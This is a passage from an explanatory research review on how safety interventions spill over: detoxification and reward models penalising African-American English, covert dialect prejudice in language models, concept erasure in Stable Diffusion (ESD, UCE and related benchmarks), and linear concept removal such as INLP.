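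Training on mainstream text may also help a model less with the dialect than one would expect. Yang calculated how training on each problem would change a model's weights, and compared the changes with a measure that equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Versions of the same problem in different dialects scored 0.35, while unrelated problems in mainstream English scored 0.57. But deleting 15% of the characters from a mainstream problem gave a similar score of 0.36, so the measure seems to respond largely to spelling.

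Adding more dialect text from the web might not help much. Native speakers who read C4 texts for Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of the texts with dialect features had probably not come from a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. Automatic filters usually favoured transcripts of natural speech over tweets or lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online. The choice of sources may therefore matter more than the choice of filter.

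A shortage of dialect text might help explain why detoxification widens the gap, since fine-tuning could first erode the abilities a model had the least data to learn. But the shortage doesn't fully explain it. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the unfiltered model was good at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering harmed its predictions of that text most.

Some of the general damage probably came from training on comments and testing on tweets. Xu and colleagues consider this mismatch part of the reason that perplexity rose even on harmless mainstream tweets. If it caused the whole 2.1-fold increase, and affected tweets with identity words equally, a further factor of about 2.0 would remain unexplained for the tweets with identity words. However, tweets in the dialect may differ from news-site comments more than mainstream tweets do. The only baseline was the original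 GPT-2, and a copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen comments would have allowed a fairer comparison. Welbl and colleagues' results suggest that the mismatch is not the main cause of the disparity, because the disparity still appeared when both their filtered and unfiltered models learned from web pages.

Their human ratings also help separate real toxicity from classifier error. They gave the unfiltered model tweets and generated 25 continuations of each. The Perspective API found at least one toxic continuation for 72% of the tweets in African-American English and 59% of those in mainstream English. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect, and their average toxicity scores were 0.11 for African-American English and 0.10 for mainstream English, a difference well within the margin of error. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the raters had no special instructions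 about dialect. Still, the ratings suggest that the gap the classifier found was mostly due to its own errors.

Classifier errors matter more as detoxification gets stronger. Suppose that 10% of a model's texts are toxic, and that a classifier catches all of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 31% of its flags are false alarms. Once detoxification has reduced toxic text to 1%, about 83% of the flags are false alarms, so further detoxification mostly penalizes harmless text. In practice, Welbl and colleagues found that after strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of the Perspective API's confident toxicity scores. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that the API considered probably toxic contained the word "gay".

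### Correcting the labels

Zhou and colleagues first tried to remove the bias from a toxicity classifier with automatic methods that had worked on other language tasks. One method trained the classifier alongside a simple model whose only input was the estimated dialect, so that the classifier would learn to rely on other information. Others trained it on a third of the data, chosen by how easy each tweet was to classify.

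They then corrected some of the labels. They assumed that a tweet should have the same label in either dialect, and had the language model GPT-3 translate the African-American English tweets labelled toxic into mainstream English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, or 12%. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them on average.

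The table shows how often the resulting classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in the dialect, and how many tweets they flagged in a separate set whose authors had stated their race.

| Training | False alarms on dialect tweets | Flagged, White authors | Flagged, African American authors | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 5.4 |
| With the dialect-only model | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 5.1 |
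| Random third | 16.7% | 8.3% | 13.2% | 5.0 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% | 5.3 |
| Easiest third | 19.5% | 8.5% | 16.3% | 7.8 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Correcting the labels removed about a quarter of the false alarms and a third of the racial gap. None of the automatic methods in the table reduced the gap much more than training on a random third of the data. A method that discourages reliance on dialect still trains the classifier to reproduce the labels, including the wrong ones. The automatic methods did better with identity words. Training on the hardest third of the data cut false alarms on harmless mentions of minority identities from 10.2% to 6.3%, with no loss of overall accuracy.

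Label errors may cause more or less than a third of the gap. The procedure missed some errors and introduced others, and the false-alarm rates come from test labels with the same flaws. The comparison by race also assumes that Black and White authors write toxic tweets equally often. The corrections reduced the correlation between dialect and toxic labels only from 0.41 to 0.35. Some of the remaining correlation may be real, since swear words are strongly associated with toxic labels in this dataset, and some may reflect errors that GPT-3 and the classifiers missed.

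The researchers did not recommend the method for practical use, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little of the dialect. They suggested hiring annotators who speak it. They also did not use the corrected classifier to detoxify a language model, so any benefit there is still unmeasured.

### Reward models

Current chat models get much of their training signal from *reward models*, which are trained on human preferences to score answers. A reward model can pass on a bias against a dialect even if nobody has labelled anything as toxic. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, which were converted into African-American English using grammar and spelling rules. Both versions were then scored by 17 reward models. On average, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often in the dialect,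 and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the mistakes concerned safety. In one example, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. One reward model scored a refusal above an answer that supplied "1234" when the text was in mainstream English, but reversed that ranking for the dialect version.

When the prompt was in the dialect, all 17 reward models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the dialect. Training with these rewards would teach a chat model to avoid answering in the dialect. Some users may want that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used mainstream English, though few users would want a reward model that is worse at recognising a good answer.

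The preference for mainstream English was much less consistent in human-written text. On pairs of tweets and transcribed speech, six of the models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured the dialect, and two showed no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and don't resemble a chatbot's answers, so their scores may be less meaningful. However, the converted texts may have scored lower because the conversion rules made them unnatural.

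Yang's tests of ten reward models also provide evidence against a uniform penalty on the dialect. Yang kept the answer fixed and changed only the dialect of the problem, so these tests measured how dialect in a user's question affects the score. Eight models showed a significant difference, but its direction depended on the task. On average, the models gave higher scores to the mainstream version for algorithm problems and to the dialect version for logic and planning problems. All the effects were small. When Yang scored single tokens, those found only in dialect texts received higher rewards than those found only in mainstream texts. Because the direction of the bias varies by task, a developer could not correct it by adding a fixed bonus for the dialect.

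Finished chat models still tend to replace the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, published in July 2026, tested six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters on 17,479 tweets in the dialect and machine translations of them. After the words "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. This is more troublesome than a chatbot answering in mainstream English, because a model that edits or completes a user's message changes the user's own voice. All six models had been through instruction training, and it is unclear how much that contributed because their base versions were not compared.

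### Overt and covert prejudice

A model can learn to avoid racist statements and still judge people by their dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with tweets in African American English and Standard American English, some of them in pairs with the same meaning. The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability of adjectives like "lazy" and "intelligent". These prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly.

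To measure the effect of training on human feedback, researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the adjectives each model most strongly associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named African Americans, the average rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When the prompt indicated race only through dialect, the average was −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

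Human feedback thus suppressed the overt stereotypes and left the covert ones roughly unchanged. The gap between them grew only because the overt stereotypes improved, so this comparison gives no evidence of amplification. Covert prejudice did grow with model size, even though larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect. But making a model larger doesn't suppress anything, so that growth isn't spillover. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that human feedback didn't improve the covert stereotypes because the common datasets for this training contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

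The covert associations affected decisions. The researchers asked language models to convict or acquit hypothetical defendants based only on a single text by each defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in mainstream English.

More recent models have the same problem. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate dialect and mainstream versions of tweets on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three tended to rate the mainstream versions more favourably. The gap generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Testing a model on one text at a time could therefore underestimate its bias when it ranks job applicants.

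Kondapally and colleagues also report that overt bias was at least as large as covert bias, contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' findings, but the two studies measured overt bias differently. Kondapally and colleagues named a tweet's dialect in the prompt and included the tweet, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any dialect. A model could have learned to speak well of a group while still giving low ratings to text labelled as that group's dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three chat models wrote stories about African Americans' upbringings that were stereotyped despite their extremely positive language.

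Safety-trained models may now react more to a stated identity than to a dialect. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, religion, gender and politics. The models refused more often when the user's introduction included "I'm Black Male". When the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in African-American English, refusals fell almost to zero, and the completions were more negative on sensitive subjects. The increase in refusals resembles the damage that detoxification did to GPT-2's handling of identity words, although the method was different. The dialect result comes from one artificial instruction, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so everyday writing in the dialect might have a different effect.

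Attempts to reduce covert bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the same scores it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the average difference shrank for about half of the twelve traits. When it compared two tweets directly, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight. Instructing the model to be fair sometimes worked better, but the results depended heavily on the wording.

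*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports better results for the narrower goal of making models continue a text in its original dialect. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations on dialect and mainstream versions of the same text. They then added a multiple of this difference to the activations in four layers while the model was generating. This improved the match between context and continuation about twice as much as the best alternative, and largely preserved fluency in mainstream English. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so a service could apply it only for users who want it. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Black users want to choose when a model uses the dialect.

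## Erasing a concept from an image generator

Spillover is easier to measure in image generators than in language models, because a developer can name the target in a word or two and then check what else the model still draws. Most experiments use Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download and edit.

### How a word steers the picture

The text encoder's output for each token is an *embedding* of several hundred numbers. In every cross-attention layer, two matrices of weights convert an embedding c into a key, k = W_k·c, and a value, v = W_v·c. Each location in the emerging picture has a query q, which the layer computes from what is already there. The location's weighted average is then

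output = Σ softmax(q · k_i) · v_i,

where the sum runs over the tokens and the softmax turns the matches between query and keys into weights that add up to one. The key determines where a word acts, and the value determines what it contributes there.

Stable Diffusion's original text encoder lets each token's embedding include information from the tokens before it. In "a wooden bench and a bird", for example, the embedding of "bird" can contain some information about "wooden".

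Some layers never receive the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, in which locations in the picture exchange information, contributed in both pictures.

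### ESD: fine-tuning away from a word

The same paper introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which needs only the name of the target concept c and no training images. When a user asks for c, the edited model should draw from

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η,

where P_old(c | x) is the probability that the picture x shows c, and η sets the strength. This is the earlier penalty formula with λ = η and log P_old(c | x) as the measure of the target. Pictures that merely resemble the target lose probability too.

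To train towards this distribution, ESD repeats three steps:

1. The edited model partly denoises a picture for the prompt c, which gives x_t.
2. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in x_t twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference, d = ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t), represents what the word contributes.
3. The program adjusts the edited weights to reduce the squared distance between the edited model's prediction for c and the value ε_old(x_t) − η·d.

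Classifier-free guidance adds a multiple of d to strengthen a word's effect, and ESD subtracts it. At η = 1, the edited model learns to respond to the word as strongly as before, but in the opposite direction. Training took 1,000 steps, with one picture per step.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u changes only the other weights. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some of its features from pictures in other artists' styles. ESD-x had little effect unless the prompt named Van Gogh.

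The objective has no term for other concepts, a weakness that *CRCE* (2025) also points out. To measure the effect on other concepts, the ESD researchers erased ten kinds of object one at a time with ESD-u and had an image classifier label 500 pictures of each kind. On average, the classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of its pictures, down from 78.2% before the edit. Its accuracy on the other nine kinds fell from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" lowered accuracy on the rest the most, from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" lowered it only from 78.7% to 71.6%, but that edit mostly removed crosses and left the buildings recognisable.

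### UCE: computing the new weights directly

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a single calculation. In their method, UCE, the developer lists the concepts to edit (the set E), a replacement c* for each, and the concepts to preserve (the set P). An artist's name might get the replacement "art", and "nudity" gets an empty prompt. For both W_k and W_v, UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

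Σ_E |W·c_i − W_old·c_i*|² + Σ_P |W·c_j − W_old·c_j|².

The first sum makes each target produce its replacement's keys and values, and the second holds the preserved concepts in place. Because the expression is quadratic in W, setting its derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

W = (Σ_E W_old·c_i*·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹.

The whole edit takes less than a minute.

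A simpler case shows why neighbouring concepts move. Suppose there is one target c with replacement r and, instead of a list of preserved concepts, a general penalty λ·|W − W_old|² on changing the matrix. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model*, give the resulting weight change for any number of targets with λ = 1. For a single target and any λ, it becomes

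W − W_old = W_old·(r − c)·cᵀ / (c·c + λ).

Multiplying this by the embedding z of some other concept gives the change in that concept's key or value:

change for z = W_old·(r − c) × (c·z) / (c·c + λ).

Every concept therefore shifts in the same direction as the target, by an amount proportional to the overlap c·z. If λ is small and the embeddings are equally long, the ratio of a concept's shift to the target's is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. With a cosine of 0.8 between "horse" and "donkey", erasing horses moves the key and value for "donkey" 80% as far as those for "horse", while a concept with a cosine of 0.1 moves 10% as far. Putting "donkey" on the preserved list can cancel its shift, but this requires anticipating that donkeys will be affected.

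ESD-x has a similar weakness because an ordinary gradient step changes W by an error vector times cᵀ, so the effect on z again depends on c·z. In ESD-u, the relevant overlap is between image features, which may be why it affected so many painting styles.

The UCE researchers found no such harm in their own test. They erased the same ten kinds of object without preserving any others, and accuracy on the others rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. But those ten include a fish, a church, a chain saw and a parachute, which have little in common. Erasing many similar things was harder. Erasing 100 artists had little effect on ordinary pictures, but erasing 500 lowered a score for how well pictures match their captions from 31.3 to 21.1, even though the researchers had put another 500 artists on the preserved list.

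UCE can also reduce social biases, but these edits can affect other attributes that are correlated in the model's output, even when the embeddings don't overlap. Of 100 pictures for "a native american person", 96 showed men, compared with 48 for "a black person". An edit that makes a model draw more Native American people could therefore also make it draw more men.

### How much other concepts lose

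Saha and colleagues tested neighbouring concepts systematically with their SEE benchmark. They described 79 everyday objects by size, colour and material, with three options for each attribute plus the option of omitting it. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They generated four pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion and with versions edited by six erasure methods, then checked the contents using CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

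The unedited model correctly drew the concepts that erasure was meant to preserve 92% of the time, as measured by CLIP. After erasure, accuracy was between 53% and 67%, depending on the method. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the target. When Saha and colleagues erased "cup" with four of the methods, the share of correct wine glasses fell from 91% to between 41% and 47%.

The study's limitations passage wrongly describes it as covering closed-form methods and excluding fine-tuned ones. ESD and AdvUnlearn are fine-tuned, SPM trains a small adapter, and MACE trains adapters and then merges them with a formula, as *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains. Only UCE and RECE rely on closed-form edits, and they preserved other concepts better than the other four methods.

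In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built another benchmark, EraseBench, to test different kinds of relationship between concepts. After erasing "cat", for example, they asked the model for tigers and cheetahs. They also tested pairs that people mention together but that need not look alike, such as the sun and the moon. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) compared the effects on similar objects and randomly chosen ones. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a classifier found the requested concept, for methods tested on at least two of the benchmarks.

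| Model | SEE: all kept concepts | EraseBench: look-alikes | EraseBench: pairs | EMMA: similar objects | EMMA: random objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.2 | 85.0 | 88.5 | 94.5 | 94.4 |
| UCE | 66.9 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 93.4 |
| MACE | 55.5 | 66.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 91.6 |
| ESD | 53.9 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 74.6 | 87.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 54.9 | 64.3 | 64.6 | – | – |

All three benchmarks found that erasure harms other concepts and that UCE harms them least, but the amount of harm varied. With UCE, scores on other concepts fell by 25 percentage points in SEE but only about 2 in EraseBench, even though SEE's kept concepts are mostly unrelated to the target and EraseBench's are closely related to it. Some of the harm in SEE may come from shared words, because its targets include phrases such as "blue couch" and its test prompts reuse the same adjectives. With every method, erasing "blue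 couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair. Shared words can't explain all of the harm, though, because erasing "large bed" also made it harder to draw a red clock. The benchmarks also used different classifiers and prompts, and scoring the images from one benchmark's prompts with another's classifier would show how much this matters.

Part of UCE's advantage comes from weaker erasure. In the look-alike tests, a classifier still found the erased object in 41.8% of UCE's pictures, compared with 24.5% for ESD and 8.7% for AdvUnlearn.

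EMMA's random objects help separate general damage from damage due to similarity. ESD lost about 7 points on random objects and 20 on similar ones, so roughly a third of its loss on similar objects might have occurred whichever concept was erased. MACE lost 3 points on random objects and 15 on similar ones.

The EraseBench pairs lost about as much as the look-alikes. This suggests that erasure can damage concepts that don't resemble the target, but it doesn't show whether co-occurrence in the training pictures is responsible. Words that people often use together can also have similar embeddings, and some of the loss is probably general damage to the model. Artistic styles were more fragile. Pictures in the style of related artists were recognisable 69.0% of the time with the original model, 61.0% after UCE and 27.4% after AdvUnlearn.

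Recognition rates alone understate the damage that UCE does, because a picture can contain the right object and still be worse. Amara and colleagues scored pictures for visible distortions using a model trained on human feedback, with higher scores meaning fewer distortions. After they erased "cat", the score for related animals fell from 87.7 to between 72 and 75 for all three methods they tested, including UCE. Common faults included misaligned body parts and cropped animals. Eleven people also compared pairs of pictures from the original and edited models without being told which was which, and generally preferred the quality of the original model's pictures.

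### Where the adjective goes

To measure attribute leakage, Saha and colleagues erased an object from the model, then used prompts that paired it with a second object, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". They checked how often the attribute, here "wooden", appeared with the bench and how often it appeared on the bird. The table gives CLIP's results, ordered by how thoroughly each method removed the target.

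| Model | Attribute on its own object | Attribute on the other object |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| RECE | 24.4% | 57.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.5% | 60.0% |
| MACE | 29.3% | 58.9% |
| UCE | 31.6% | 52.1% |
| ESD | 32.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 33.0% | 61.1% |

Leakage rose by 17 to 26 percentage points from the original 35%, a relative increase of about 50% to 75%. The paper's introduction gives the percentage-point figures as percentages.

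The researchers also mapped where in the picture each word received attention. In the original model, "wooden" acted mainly on the bench. After the erasure, the bench was gone, the attention had moved to the bird, and the bird was made of wood. The maps don't establish why this happened, and the shift in attention could be partly a result of the leakage. The model computes its queries from the unfinished picture, so once a bird begins to look wooden, that part of the picture may match the key for "wooden" better.

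A simpler explanation is that an adjective attaches to whatever object is left in the picture. The unedited model nearly always draws the bench, so "wooden" can apply to it, but the edited models usually leave the bench out. The unedited model might make just as many wooden birds in pictures where the bench happened to be missing. If so, the erasure removed the bench but did no further damage to the way the model assigns attributes.

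A rough test using the published figures suggests that missing objects could explain most of the leakage, while some methods also change how the model handles attributes. If missing objects were the only cause, the methods that remove the target most thoroughly should leak the most, but RECE removes the most and leaks less than SPM, which removes the least. If the unedited model puts the attribute on the other object 33% of the time when the target is present and 61% of the time when it is missing, those rates reproduce both its overall 35% and UCE's 52%, so missing objects could account for all of UCE's leakage. The same rates predict only about 52% for SPM, 9 points below its published figure. This calculation treats the first column of the table as the share of pictures that contain the target, which is only approximately true.

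The best control would change only the prompt's embeddings and leave the model's weights alone. For UCE, a researcher could give the unedited model the replacement's embedding in place of the one for "bench", leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and count the wooden birds. If they were as common as in the edited model, the change in weights would have had no additional effect on how often they appear. The researcher could also ask the edited model for "a wooden table and a bird", with tables not erased. More wooden birds than the unedited model produces would indicate that the edit had damaged the model's ability to match attributes to the right objects. Wooden birds in response to "a bird" alone would mean that the edit had changed the concept of a bird itself.

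These measurements may overstate leakage. Leakage was greatest for size, but a doughnut may look large only because there is no couch beside it. The classifiers may also detect attributes too readily. CLIP found the attribute on the other object in 60.9% of ESD's pictures, yet in the benchmark's main test ESD correctly drew the objects it was meant to keep only 53.9% of the time. Objects may survive better in prompts that name two of them, or CLIP may sometimes have counted pictures that had the attribute but not the object.

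### Removing nudity

Sexual content is one of the most common targets of erasure, and it is correlated with gender in many image collections. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined a sample of pictures from CivitAI, a site where people share image generators and their output. Of the pictures showing women, 85.4% were not rated safe, compared with 73.7% of those showing men. Deleting all the pictures not rated safe would leave 14.6% of the pictures of women and 26.3% of those of men, which would cut the ratio of women to men by 45%. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 had a similar effect on training data. Erasing sexual content from a finished model may not have the same effect, because an edit can change what the word "nudity" produces without changing what "a person" produces.

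The evidence so far suggests a small effect at most. Wei and colleagues generated pictures from a neutral prompt, such as "a person walking down a street", and from versions with "a man" and "a woman". Their bias score is the average similarity of the neutral pictures to the male ones minus their average similarity to the female ones. It was 0.005 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and between 0.006 and 0.011 after each of four methods had erased inappropriate content. The differences are tiny and based on about 150 pictures per version. They are also averages over seven targets, which include violence and hate as well as sexual content. Erasing ordinary objects with ESD raised the score to 0.014, compared with 0.007 for inappropriate content, so the shift was not specific to nudity.

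The CLIP-based scores that Wei and colleagues report don't support their statement that ESD also consistently amplified ethnic bias. After ESD, the score comparing White with Black people fell in every category of target, from 0.031 to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score comparing White with Asian people stayed the same or fell. A more direct test of gender would be to prompt the original and edited models for images of swimmers, dancers and doctors, then count the women and record what they are wearing.

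How much erasing nudity affects the rest of the body depends on how the method represents nudity. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) examined whether erasing nudity also removed body parts that should have remained. SalUn, which learns from a set of explicit images, did worst, and the paper attributes the damage to the model associating the entire human body with nudity. Explicit photographs also show arms, faces and skin, so the training examples alone don't distinguish nudity from these other features. Methods that trained on safe images instead changed the meaning of the target word and avoided this problem.

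Stronger erasure also does more damage to images of objects unrelated to bodies. The ESD researchers erased nudity at three strengths, set by η, and then generated images of ten kinds of object, such as parachutes and petrol pumps. At η = 1, the edit removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on the objects by 7%. At η = 3, the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10, they were 92% and 34%. Raising η from 1 to 10 therefore removed only 9 percentage points more nudity but made the drop in accuracy almost five times as large.

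Gandikota and colleagues compared 30,000 generated pictures with real photographs of everyday scenes, using a standard measure of distance between two sets of images. At its weakest setting, ESD-u slightly improved the match, reducing the distance from 14.50 to 13.68, possibly because the photographs contained no nudity. At η = 3, the distance rose to 17.27.

Many complaints about distorted bodies concern models whose developers filtered the training data. After the release of Stable Diffusion 2.0, users reported that removing explicit images and other subjects had made its pictures worse. In June 2024, users of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium shared pictures of people lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs, and many blamed the removal of nude images. A model trained on few images of uncovered bodies might well learn less about how limbs connect. But Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture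 and different text encoders, so we can't tell from the complaints whether filtering was the cause. Testing this would require training the same model with and without the nude images, which is expensive. Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 hours of GPU time to train.

### Newer models

SEE covered Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, with similar results for all three. Many newer generators, including Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, use *flow matching*, in which the network learns to move along a roughly straight path from noise to a picture instead of predicting noise. These two models also process text and picture together in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rather than passing the text in through separate cross-attention layers.

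These changes affect both methods. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because of how that model generates images. However, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted an ESD-based objective to Flux in *EraseAnything++*, so the difficulty lies more in the original procedure than in the idea of negative guidance. UCE transfers only to architectures with linear cross-attention projections. Flux also uses a text encoder whose embeddings represent whole sentences more than single words. Fan and colleagues found that this made the usual similarity measures less useful for identifying unrelated concepts, so the similarity between two isolated words may not reliably predict which related concepts erasure will damage.

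ESD and UCE are still common baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses both. We can't use the side effects measured for these methods on older models to predict how large the same effects would be in Flux.

Video generators have a further problem, because an edit has to work across many frames. Fan and colleagues, who were presenting a competing method, report that the existing method T2VUnlearning often removes or badly degrades the main subject of a video along with the target. They also report that VideoEraser, another existing method, tends to produce nearly still videos in which the action in the prompt never happens. A benchmark of still images could not detect this kind of spillover. Independent tests of both methods would be valuable.

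## Removing a direction from a model's internal representation

A developer can also suppress a concept, such as gender, by removing its direction from a model's activations. Researchers first used this method to stop classifiers from relying on gender or race, and later to reduce stereotypes in language models.

### Projection

Let z be the list of numbers with which a model represents an input, and let w be the direction to remove, scaled to length 1. The product w·z measures how far z extends along w, and *projection* subtracts that part:

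z' = z − (w·z)w.

After the removal, w·z' = w·z − (w·z)(w·w) = 0 for every input, so a probe that reads the concept along w always outputs the same value. The component of z perpendicular to w does not change.

The direction usually comes from a linear probe. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, pointed out that one projection is often not enough, because a new probe can find the concept along another direction. Their method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on the result until no probe does better than guessing the most common label. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

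"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Before INLP, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with a male bias from words with a female bias. After 35 rounds, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, no better than chance. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP protects only against linear classifiers.

### Why a probe picks up correlated features

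Projection removes whatever the probe uses, which may include more than the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use features correlated with the concept even when the concept's own features are enough to classify accurately.

Their proof assumes conditions that should favour a clean probe. The representation splits neatly into features caused by the concept (gender, for example) and features for the model's main task (recognising a profession, for example). A linear probe can classify every training example correctly using the concept's features alone. The representation is fixed and centred on zero, and training maximises the probe's *margin*, the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples.

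The last assumption is about the few examples nearest the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept's features. If the main-task features can also separate these examples by concept, the probe with the largest margin will always give the main-task features some weight, even if they don't correlate with the concept in the rest of the data.

An invented two-dimensional example shows why. Let the first number represent profession, positive for nurses and negative for surgeons, and the second represent gender, positive for women and negative for men. Suppose the hardest training examples are a woman at (0.6, 0.8) and a man at (−0.6, −0.8). Both are 0.8 from the boundary of a probe that reads only gender, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 from the boundary of the slanted probe w = (0.6, 0.8). If all the other examples are at least that far away, both probes are perfectly accurate, but training produces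 the slanted one because it has the larger margin.

Now take two nurses who were not in the training data, a woman at (0.5, 1) and a man at (0.5, −1). The slanted probe gives 1.1 for her and −0.5 for him, so it classifies both correctly. Projection then moves them to

(0.5, 1) − 1.1 · (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.16, 0.12)

(0.5, −1) + 0.5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

Before the projection, a classifier that uses only the profession number labeled both people as nurses. After it, the classifier labels the woman a surgeon and the man a nurse. Each person's new profession number is 0.64 times the old one minus 0.48 times the gender number, so the projection has made a fair classifier depend on gender. Removing the true gender direction, (0, 1), would have put both people at (0.5, 0).

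Further rounds can't repair this. Everyone's point is now on a single line, and if the next probe still finds gender along that line, the second projection moves every point to (0, 0), which also destroys the information about profession. With more dimensions the process takes longer, but Kumar and colleagues proved that each new projection generally shortens the representation, so enough rounds can erase everything.

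### Testing projection on clean classifiers

Real networks don't satisfy all these assumptions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without them. They first trained classifiers only on examples that shared one value of the unwanted concept, so that the classifiers did not use it. Removing the concept should then have left them unchanged.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
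| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words such as "never" |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

For each dataset, the researchers made versions in which the task and concept labels agreed on between half of the examples (no correlation) and nearly all of them. On the synthetic text, INLP eventually reduced accuracy on the main task to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and did so faster when the correlation was stronger. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every level except zero correlation, and on the two Twitter datasets it fell below 60%.

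Stopping as soon as accuracy on the main task drops avoids the collapse but can leave a classifier that depends on the concept. In the synthetic text, the researchers changed a sentence's length and measured how the prediction changed. When the labels agreed on 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length.

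Nobody can change the race of a tweet's author in this way, so Kumar and colleagues proposed a *spuriousness score* for real data. It uses the examples that go against the correlation, such as contradictions without a negation word:

ψ = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier on these examples) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on them)|.

If a clean classifier gets 80% of the examples right and the tested one gets 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score correlated strongly (0.83) with the direct measurement. Because the score uses an absolute value, it also rises when the tested classifier beats the clean one, so a high score doesn't always mean the tested classifier did worse.

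The researchers found similar problems with *adversarial removal*, which trains a network to do its task while making a probe for the concept fail. On MultiNLI this lowered the spuriousness score but left it well above zero, and on the two Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. It also caused a classifier that had not used the concept to start using it.

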